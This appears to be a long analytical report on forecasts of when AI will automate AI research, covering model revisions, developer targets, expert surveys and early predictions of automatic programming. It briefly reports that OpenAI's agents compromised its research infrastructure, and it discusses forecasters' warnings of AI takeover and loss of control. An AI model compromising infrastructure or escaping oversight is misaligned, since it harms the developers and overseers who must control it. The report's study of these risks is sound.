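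Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that for AI progress to accelerate by itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. From the speed-ups that engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, a 9% gain per point compounds to about 3.6 times the productivity in a year, and a 15% gain to about eight times. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback is getting stronger and could cross the 15% threshold soon.

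Their estimate covers only the work that AI does and leaves out better choices of experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn added the effect of better choices, using the recent rate of improvement on TasteVal. With this addition, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to human staff. If people still receive a third of the research budget, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. At a company that still depends on its researchers and spends heavily on experiments, the loop would probably remain too weak to sustain itself.

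A company could reach an SAR in 2027 even if the loop is weak. The condition assumes constant staff and chips, but both are growing, and that growth alone could be enough. The condition matters more for what happens after an SAR, and for any forecast that relies on progress speeding up further before then.

### The revision of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues had not expected the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI that METR's figures implied. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The group then estimated the date of an SAR in several ways:

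| Method | Main input | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of AI progress, continued in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per point of the Epoch index | How quickly each point's effect on software research is growing | July or December 2027 |
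| Automation levels | Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Speed-ups reported by staff, continued exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Software progress that sustains itself | Some time in 2027 |

The research-taste method gives July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in its inputs. The Epoch-index method gives December if the staff's reported speed-ups are accurate, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier. The methods based on taste, labor uplift and automation levels leave out any further acceleration from AI, and including it would make their dates earlier. But staff may exaggerate their speed-ups, and correcting for that would make the labor-uplift date later.

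All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%. For both milestones to arrive in 2027, AI would have to go from matching the best AI researchers to matching top experts in almost every field within months.

Most of the six methods use the same few facts about one company, so the agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The filtered model uses METR's estimate directly as an input. The labor-uplift date and one version of the Epoch-index date come from Anthropic's staff surveys, and another version of the Epoch-index date comes from Anthropic's ratings of its own work. Davidson's model adds little independent support, because its date holds only if software progress sustains itself,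 and Cunningham and colleagues had found that it was not yet doing so.

The earliest date, February 2027, is the least secure. The group kept its old model and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of the simulations remained. In those, AI's contribution grows unusually fast, so they predict a very early SAR. If AI's actual contribution reached 1.7 for a reason missing from the model, these simulations would be unreliable for forecasting the following months. When the group also tried keeping only simulations in which AI's contribution had been 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because in most of the others it had been growing even faster.

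In the median surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. TasteVal supports this for problems with a clear score. The rejected papers do not support it for open questions, nor does METR's November finding that its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better.

Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their August model had been so wrong. The forecast depends heavily on the reason. If AI's taste had improved faster than they thought, the acceleration should continue. If Anthropic had gained from an unusually large training run, as Ord suggested, part of the acceleration should fade. And if the true acceleration was near the low end of METR's range, the model was less wrong than it seemed.

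The redactions in METR's report make this hard to settle. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one sceptic thought METR's report "is missing too much", and that Cotra, who works at METR and takes the risk of a fast takeoff very seriously, also called for much more and better evidence. In thezvi, Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He also thought anyone who had believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements should have made most of this change to their dates months before.

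The revision's earlier dates are justified. Even the methods that assume no further acceleration mostly give dates in 2027, and the faster pace on measurable tasks is hard to explain away entirely. But the evidence better supports a substantial chance of an SAR in 2027 than the group's view that one is likely.

### The case for a longer gap

The strongest reason to expect a longer gap is that nobody has measured how quickly AI is improving at the parts of taste that TasteVal leaves out. Suppose that when AI masters coding, it chooses research problems as well as a median researcher and must become four times as good to match the best researchers. At the recent rate on TasteVal, one doubling every 3.0 months, the two doublings needed would take six months. At the rate before December 2025, they would take 28 months. If AI started at half the median researcher's level, it would need a third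 doubling, and the gap would be nine months at the recent rate or 42 months at the earlier one.

One reason to expect the slower rate is that developers can train a model on thousands of experiments that a program scores within minutes. They cannot do the same for the choice of a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Another reason is that TasteVal's experiments needed only one chip, while the decisive tests at a leading developer are so large and expensive that neither people nor AI get many chances to learn from them.

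Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. So far, they write, agents working alone have picked only the low-hanging fruit. A faster robot with the same reach strips the lower branches sooner, which looks like rapid progress for a while, but people still have to pick the rest. This would explain why agents do so well at making existing programs faster while OpenAI's researchers still credit people with nearly all the central ideas behind its recent models.

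An SAR would also have to be dependable, because nobody would be left to catch its mistakes. If the 80% horizon on real research tasks keeps growing as slowly as Naam found at OpenAI, a company whose staff check the agents' work could double its rate of progress and still be years from an SAR.

Some of these obstacles could disappear quickly. Developers have often trained away faults like leaving money unspent or ignoring instructions, and an SAR only needs to match the best human researchers, who also build most of their work from known methods. Poor judgement about what would answer a question looks harder to fix, because it is hard to score. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors accepted several of those papers, the case for a gap of many years would be much weaker.

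## Developers' public targets

OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for fully automated AI research. A target is something a company intends to build and plans its work around, while a forecast is what somebody expects to happen, and a claim of success is what a company says it has already built. Developers often mix these kinds of statement, and they are easy to confuse.

OpenAI (2025) announced its goals in a livestream on 28 October. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the dates as internal goals and said that the company "absolutely may be quite wrong" about them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the dates "plausible" and added that OpenAI had set goals and "missed them miserably before". The Information nevertheless described the announcement as a "very specific prediction". A plausible date can have well under a 50% chance of being right, so the announcement does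 not establish March 2028 as OpenAI's median forecast.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI set one goal for September 2026 and another for March 2028. It described both goals differently when it reported on its progress in September 2026.

| Due | Wording in October 2025 | Wording in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of compute | A system that does clearly specified research tasks while people direct it, some of them worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time |
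| March 2028 | A "fully automated AI researcher", and a system that can deliver larger research projects autonomously | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision |

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than the humans. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, although the company notes that its compute had also grown a lot. One team stopped holding office hours because so few people still needed help with failed experiments.

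Most of these figures measure how much researchers use agents. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night adds the same amount to the total whether it succeeds or fails.

OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These interventions are consistent with the claim, because the definition allows for human direction and human interns need help too. But the definition also includes tasks of a few days, and the text of OpenAI's post gives no success rate for tasks that long.

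In OpenAI's November results, unaided agents had success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long. If success keeps falling with length at the same rate, agents would complete roughly 18% of three-day tasks alone. They would complete more with help, but OpenAI has not said how much help an agent can receive and still count as an intern.

The 2026 definition only partly matches the 2025 promise. Pachocki had promised interns that would meaningfully accelerate research, and Altman had said they would run on hundreds of thousands of chips, but the new definition includes neither condition. OpenAI says separately that its data fit the impression of many of its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, which is weak evidence for the most important part of the promise.

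OpenAI had described the easier standard before September, however. In a podcast interview from about March 2026, which The Transcript Desk published as *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki said that an intern differs from an automated researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its task must be. An intern might test a particular idea for improving a model. He did not expect any system that year to act on an instruction as broad as "Go solve alignment". The Decoder reported that he already let AI spend a weekend on experiments that used to take him a week of coding, but would not let it design a complex system.

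OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information in July 2026 that he would pick GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In a later internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred OpenAI's newest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model, according to Infobae. These researchers have a stake in the company's success, but they also use the tools every day. OpenAI probably has a system at least as useful as an intern, but it has not shown that the system is dependable on work lasting several days.

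The goal for March 2028 is even more open to interpretation. Fortune (2026) describes the planned system as one that could set its own research questions, but in September OpenAI described it as working "under human supervision". If supervision means approving budgets and checking safety, the goal has changed little since 2025. If people may still choose between the system's ideas, an AI well short of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could meet the goal. Even the original wording did not require an SAR, because an automated researcher of ordinary ability would qualify.

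OpenAI could avoid a dispute in 2028 over whether it has met its goal by publishing its test in advance, including the project length, the required success rate and which decisions people may make. Its own researchers disagree about how close the goal is. One told the company he had no confidence that people would stay better than AI at generating ideas for much longer. Others said that agents still lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that people must review closely before any larger experiment.

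### Anthropic's forecasts

Anthropic has mostly published forecasts rather than targets. In March 2025, it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work through complex tasks on their own for days or weeks. Such a system could presumably do AI research, so the forecast implies automated research by early 2027.

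METR's assessment makes the early end of that range look wrong. ETV Bharat quotes METR's finding that AI at Anthropic could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training. Researchers there described "signs of life". To meet even the later date, Anthropic's AI would have to reach Nobel-level work within a few months.

In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If the first figure means by the end of 2027, his median was in the second half of 2028. After the TasteVal results of October, he thought 2027 more likely than 2028. His forecast is more useful than the one for powerful AI because it concerns a specific event and includes a roughly 40% chance that the event happens after 2028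 or never.

In June 2026, Anthropic also projected that in 2027 AI could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend in task length continued. This adds little to METR's data, since at four months per doubling, Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon would reach two working weeks in about January 2027. The projection also has the same weaknesses as that trend.

Anthropic's leaders do not always use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean the same thing. In his September essay, Dario Amodei defined it as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which is already under way. Clark's probabilities are for the extreme case, in which people play no part. Their forecasts could therefore appear to differ by years even if they agreed about the state of the technology.

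### Google and Meta

The same ambiguity explains an apparent disagreement at Google. In October 2026 Sergey Brin, a co-founder, said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and the model working together on the next version. Later that month Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reported both remarks. Brin was describing AI that helps researchers, while Pichai meant AI that can do the research without them. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reported that Pichai also said in the interview that agents were helping to build Google's models. He expected this collaboration to develop further into 2027. Neither man gave a date for automating research.

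In its safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, published around the time of Brin's remark, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on iXBT. The finding was based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. People still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. Argon solved only about half the tasks in an internal test.

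Google DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026. That was about 1.3 times the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. The company attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

The safety report also says that the share of code changes that engineers handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach 95% in 2034. If it instead grows by the same percentage each month, it will reach 95% in 2028. Two data points are not enough to tell which projection is right. Even at 95%, people would still choose the experiments.

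By the end of November, Google DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that he also promised to keep the process under human oversight. The pace may have changed in the six weeks after the safety report, but it is at least as likely that an executive in an interview needs less evidence than a safety team to claim acceleration.

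Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves and that superintelligence was in sight, but he gave no date for automated research.

### What insiders know and what they gain

Developers can see unreleased models months before anyone else, and they decide how to allocate their chips. Pichai said Google's compute today depends on decisions he made in 2024. If that two-year delay still applies, developers settled much of their compute for March 2028 in early 2026, and they know the amount better than any outside forecaster. Setting a target can also make a developer more likely to meet it. Pachocki said OpenAI organises its research around its target dates and reserves a large share of compute for the methods it expects to contribute most to general intelligence.

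Gladstone AI reported in October 2026 that most of the AI researchers it interviewed, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, expected RSI within three to 12 months, or between January and October 2027. That is earlier than Clark's probabilities from May suggest and much earlier than OpenAI's target. According to the iXBT article, the researchers expected this unless governments intervened. Their view deserves some weight, but people who expect RSI soon may be more willing to talk about it.

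The companies also gain from setting early dates. In the October 2025 livestream, OpenAI presented a new corporate structure and disclosed about $1.4 trillion in commitments for data centres and chips. Altman said the company would need much more infrastructure than that if the research Pachocki had described succeeded. Investors who doubt the 2028 goal have less reason to fund this infrastructure. An ambitious date can also attract researchers who want to be at the company when AI research is automated.

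OpenAI also defined "intern" itself, collected the data and announced that it had met the definition. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine such claims from inside a developer, even if the company then redacts much of what they find.

Safety documents can have the opposite bias, because a developer that reports a large acceleration may have to introduce costly safeguards. METR judged that Anthropic's public report in August understated the company's acceleration. Google DeepMind had the same incentive when it reported no significant acceleration, but its finding is more credible than Brin's remark because it comes with measurements. Anthropic's November statement to investors that it had met its threshold deserves more weight than an interview, since a company can face legal action for misleading investors.

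OpenAI's target is good evidence that its leaders consider automated research feasible within a few years, but it gives little reason to expect automation by March 2028 rather than one or two years later.

### How pauses affect the dates

Some of the people who set these dates have also called for slower progress. Fortune reported that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown the same weekend OpenAI announced its research intern. Amodei made his own appeal to the industry six days after the announcement.

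The 2026 pauses have so far had little effect on the targets. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it still reached the intern goal on time.

On 7 August, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure systems after early signs that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. According to the company's data, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers can often apply what they learn on one model to the next, so a pause like this delays the restricted model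 much more than it delays automated research.

Anthropic's measures of 30 November would also delay automated research only slightly. Delaying the next pretraining run by six weeks delays automated research by at most about six weeks, and probably less, because other research continues. The 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research causes an even shorter delay. If the new model made that research 20% faster than the old one, each wait would lose the equivalent of about three days' work, or about 11 days a year if Anthropic trained four such models annually.

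A slowdown could delay the dates by years if it covered every leading developer and limited total compute or the use of AI in research. In September 2026, US Representative Ro Khanna announced a bill to ban self-improving AI. OpenAI has asked the United States to lead the development of global standards. It has also said that it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough. It says its work on automated research does not mean that it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

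That condition will make the March 2028 target harder to score. OpenAI could miss it because the technology was not ready or because the company chose to wait. Only unready technology would count against forecasts of technical feasibility, and OpenAI would have an obvious reason to say it chose to wait.

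## Surveys, crowd forecasts and individual forecasters

OpenAI aims to automate AI research by March 2028, and the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In large surveys of AI specialists, the median dates are 15 to 25 years later. But most of these surveys ask about AI that can do every kind of work, and some of the answers were almost two years old when they were published.

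### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's fourth survey. Each time, the project writes to people who have published at leading AI venues and asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines HLMI as achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The project asks the other respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable. The table gives the years by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%.

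| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The HLMI date barely moved from 2016 to 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from late 2019 that put human-level AI at 2060. That survey also went back to some of the 2016 respondents, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this could be chance. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved earlier by 12 years. Some of that shift may come from a change in who was surveyed, because AI Impacts surveyed authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in its next survey.

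Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest survey, says that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. The rate was 21% in 2016. Staff of the leading developers are probably under-represented, because AI Impacts takes its names from venues where those companies publish less and less. The respondents answered in December 2024, before METR published its first time horizons, and AI Impacts released the results in September 2026. The answers could not have taken into account the coding agents that changed other forecasters' minds between those dates.

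High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) could do AI research, among other tasks. A consistent respondent must therefore expect AI to be capable of AI research no later than HLMI, and could expect it decades earlier. The 2042 date is an upper bound on when these respondents expect that capability, but a poor estimate of the date itself.

### How wording and averaging change the date

The gap between the answers on tasks and on occupations was 69 years in 2023 and still 56 years in the latest survey. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains that different participants received the two questions, so individuals were not contradicting themselves. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large.

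One plausible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of the things AI already does in tests, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses, judges and priests. They may then wonder whether anyone would accept a machine in the role, although the question is only whether a machine could do the work. The same effect could distort answers to a question about automating the occupation of AI researcher. Someone who expects AI to do each part of the job by 2035 might still give a much later date for the job as a whole.

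Forecasts also depend on the share of work AI must be able to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected that in 25 years AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that in 50 years it would be able to do 99%.

AI Impacts also has to combine very different opinions into one date. In 2016 each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. AI Impacts fitted a curve to each set of points and averaged the curves. If half the respondents were fairly sure of a date near 2035 and the other half of a date near 2080, the average curve would reach 50% in a year between the two that hardly any of them considered likely.

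For this reason AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting two points instead of a median. It summarises the experts as seeing a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. HLMI is far more demanding than an SAR, so even this comparatively cautious group did not rule out very early automation of AI research.

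### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and the institute asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

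The panel's artificial general intelligence (AGI) must meet several conditions:

- It is commercially available.
- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90% of colleagues, judged by performance in 2025.
- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

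The institute asked how likely it is that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and there is a 20% chance that it does not. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which happens around 2057 on a straight line between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. The adjustment is smaller for earlier dates, with the chance of AGI by 2039 falling from 25% to 20%.

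The panel's experts disagree widely. An earlier report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), attributed about half the variation in their forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

One question from the spring of 2026 is especially useful because it leaves little room for different definitions. The institute asked when an AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success on METR's benchmark. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey began, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate, so task length had to double 2.4 times to reach eight hours. That would happen by February 2027 if it doubled every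 four months, or by September 2027 if it doubled every seven months, which is METR's original and slowest estimate.

The median expert therefore expected the trend to slow sharply, or METR to run out of tasks that could measure it. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview reached the range that experts and superforecasters had predicted for the end of the year. The institute wrote in a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

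### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability distribution for a future event and revise it later. The site combines the entries into a community forecast. Each question has written criteria, and the site resolves the question when an event meets them.

The question on the "first general AI system" requires a single system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, scores well on tests of knowledge and programming, and can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions when connected to suitable robotic hardware. An AI could do all of AI research and still not meet these criteria because it couldn't assemble the car. A second question, on "weakly general AI", uses easier tests and has no robotics requirement.

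ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), a business article that is not very reliable, reported that by early 2026 the community forecast for the harder question had moved later, to about November 2033. In late July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed October 2032 for that question, based on about 1,900 forecasters, and August 2028 for the weaker milestone. These medians are much earlier than the surveys' medians, even with the robotic condition, and they predate METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

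### Researchers on automating their own work

Interviews are better than surveys at showing why people disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at a frontier developer, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

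Most of the researchers described the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path of gradual improvements from the early stages to the last one, while academics more often expected large obstacles that would require new ideas.

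Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the former to be harder to automate. A PhD student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, while models learn what is typical of their training data. Nobody can reliably recognise a paradigm-changing idea in advance, so it is hard to train a model to do it. Two participants thought that AI could easily produce ideas and that the hard part was rejecting the bad ones. TasteVal later showed that AI was rapidly getting better at choosing between experiments when it had a score to improve. This supports a more optimistic view of part of the problem, but it does not answer the student's argument, which was about ideas that have no score.

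Eleven participants named computing power as a possible limit and five named data. A researcher at a frontier company considered a model's ability to judge its own answers a threshold, because progress would then no longer have to wait for a person to judge them.

Field and colleagues also asked why the two groups think so differently. A former employee of an AI developer said that people inside the companies remember the objections from two and four years ago and have seen them turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, traces this caution to the "AI winters", the periods after AI researchers had promised far more than they could deliver. It adds that the recent lesson has been the opposite,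 since some approaches have worked much better than expected.

Forecasts from the companies have their own biases. People who strongly believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them, and investors reward ambitious claims. Company researchers also risk little by predicting a date that turns out to be too early, a mistake for which an academic risks ridicule.

The participants are not a fair sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some because they had published on self-improving AI, and only 25 agreed to talk. The study is good evidence about the arguments on each side but weak evidence about how many researchers hold each view.

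The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 authors of AI papers in the first nine days of October 2026. It defined recursive self-improvement as AI that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought this already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. The size of the first group suggests that many respondents, like Amodei and Brin, counted AI that only helps human researchers.

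### Named forecasters

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, has given some of the most alarming forecasts. In September 2026 he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He went further in November, in three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to thezvi's summary, Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months, and called for a pause.

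Christiano, speaking in a personal capacity, described a risk but gave no median date. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. A "reasonable chance" might mean one in ten, which would be compatible with a median well after 2027. However, AI could hardly take over within a year unless it came close to automating AI research in that time, so Christiano must give early automation a substantial probability. Mother Jones calls the six-month warning an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

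Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He distinguishes several dates that other people treat as one, including when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when an AI takeover becomes visible. He expects an SAR to lead quickly to much more general AI, but considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027.

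Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, spreads his probability much more widely. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early part of this range on METR's trend and his impression that harder-to-measure abilities are improving about as fast.

Recursive self-improvement could bring the date forward, but Alexander thinks nobody knows how research behaves when talent is abundant and compute is scarce, so progress might stall or accelerate enormously. He also lists reasons for a later date. There is less training data at the top of the range of human ability than at the bottom, AI may need to keep learning on the job in a way that present methods can't imitate, and the world may run short of computing power around 2028. He gives some probability to dates after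 2045 in case he is wrong about everything.

Other sceptical positions are harder to turn into a date. Toby Ord reads the Anthropic data as showing that one unusually large training run explains part of the acceleration. This is a reason not to extrapolate the pace of 2026, but it gives no year for automated research. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an unstoppable takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling AI, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Both views are compatible with expecting AI to automate AI research in 2027.

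### Where the twenty years come from

Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An SAR has to be good at one job inside one company, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to master every desk job, stay under a price limit and be on sale. A definition that also required widespread use could add years, since Alexander separately estimates only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

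But definitions cannot explain most of the gap between the two groups. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is close to the panel's AGI in ability, will arrive before 2028. The groups would still be about 20 years apart if they used the same definition. They also disagree about the near future, as the answers to the question about eight-hour tasks show. Someone who expects that milestone in 2030 has no reason to expect automated research in 2027.

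Forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found in 2018 that the conference a person attended significantly affected every forecast, and that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates. In February 2026, the median date for AGI among 59 prominent people in AI safety and related fields was 2033. Such people may expect AGI early because they have studied the question, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it early. Their forecasts are also less independent than those of thousands of survey respondents. Mother Jones describes a small world in which two of the most influential voices, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, are married to each other.

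Many survey respondents have probably spent little time on the subject. One PhD student told Field and colleagues that most AI researchers don't think about it at all. This is a good reason to give less weight to the AI Impacts medians, but a weaker reason to discount the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members explain their forecasts in writing and return to related questions each month. Superforecasters, whom the institute selects for their accuracy, gave almost the same AGI date as the experts.

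The age of the survey answers is a more important difference than access to unreleased models. The AI Futures Project expected automated coding around 2030 from public evidence, long before METR reported on Anthropic's internal models. Lifland's median for an SAR moved by about three years in November 2026 alone, after all these surveys had closed. New evidence may well move the panel's dates too, but an update of the same size would still leave its median in the late 2040s.

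The remaining disagreement is about whether the recent pace will continue and whether automated research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else. The panel's forecast for eight-hour tasks is a reason to trust the panel less on the pace of progress in software. We can infer little from that forecast about the other desk jobs that the panel's AGI must master. Results in those jobs are often harder to check than code, so the experts' caution may prove better founded there.

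## Predictions before 2020 of automatic programming and self-improving machines

Computer scientists have predicted automatic programming since the 1950s, and self-improving machines for almost as long. Sceptics cite these predictions as a reason to distrust forecast dates like 2027. Some of the predictions were badly wrong, but others were more modest than later readers assume, and a few largely came true.

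### The end of coding

In 1954 IBM was designing FORTRAN, a language in which scientists could write a calculation almost as they would in algebra. A program called a compiler would translate it into instructions for IBM's 704 computer. IBM (1954) wrote that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging".

At the time, "coding" meant only part of a programmer's work. *Digital Computers Advanced Coding Techniques* (1954), a set of course notes, lists eight steps in preparing and running a program, starting with analysing the problem and planning the solution. Coding, the third step, meant turning the finished plan into machine instructions. The notes describe coding, typing and debugging as essentially routine work that a computer could in principle do.

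IBM also treated coding as separate from "analysis and programming". It estimated that, of every dollar spent on solving a problem, less than 25 cents went to analysis and programming, about 25 cents to running the finished program, and the rest, slightly more than half, to coding and debugging. As Amdahl's law implies, even eliminating the cost of coding and debugging would let a budget buy only a little more than twice as much.

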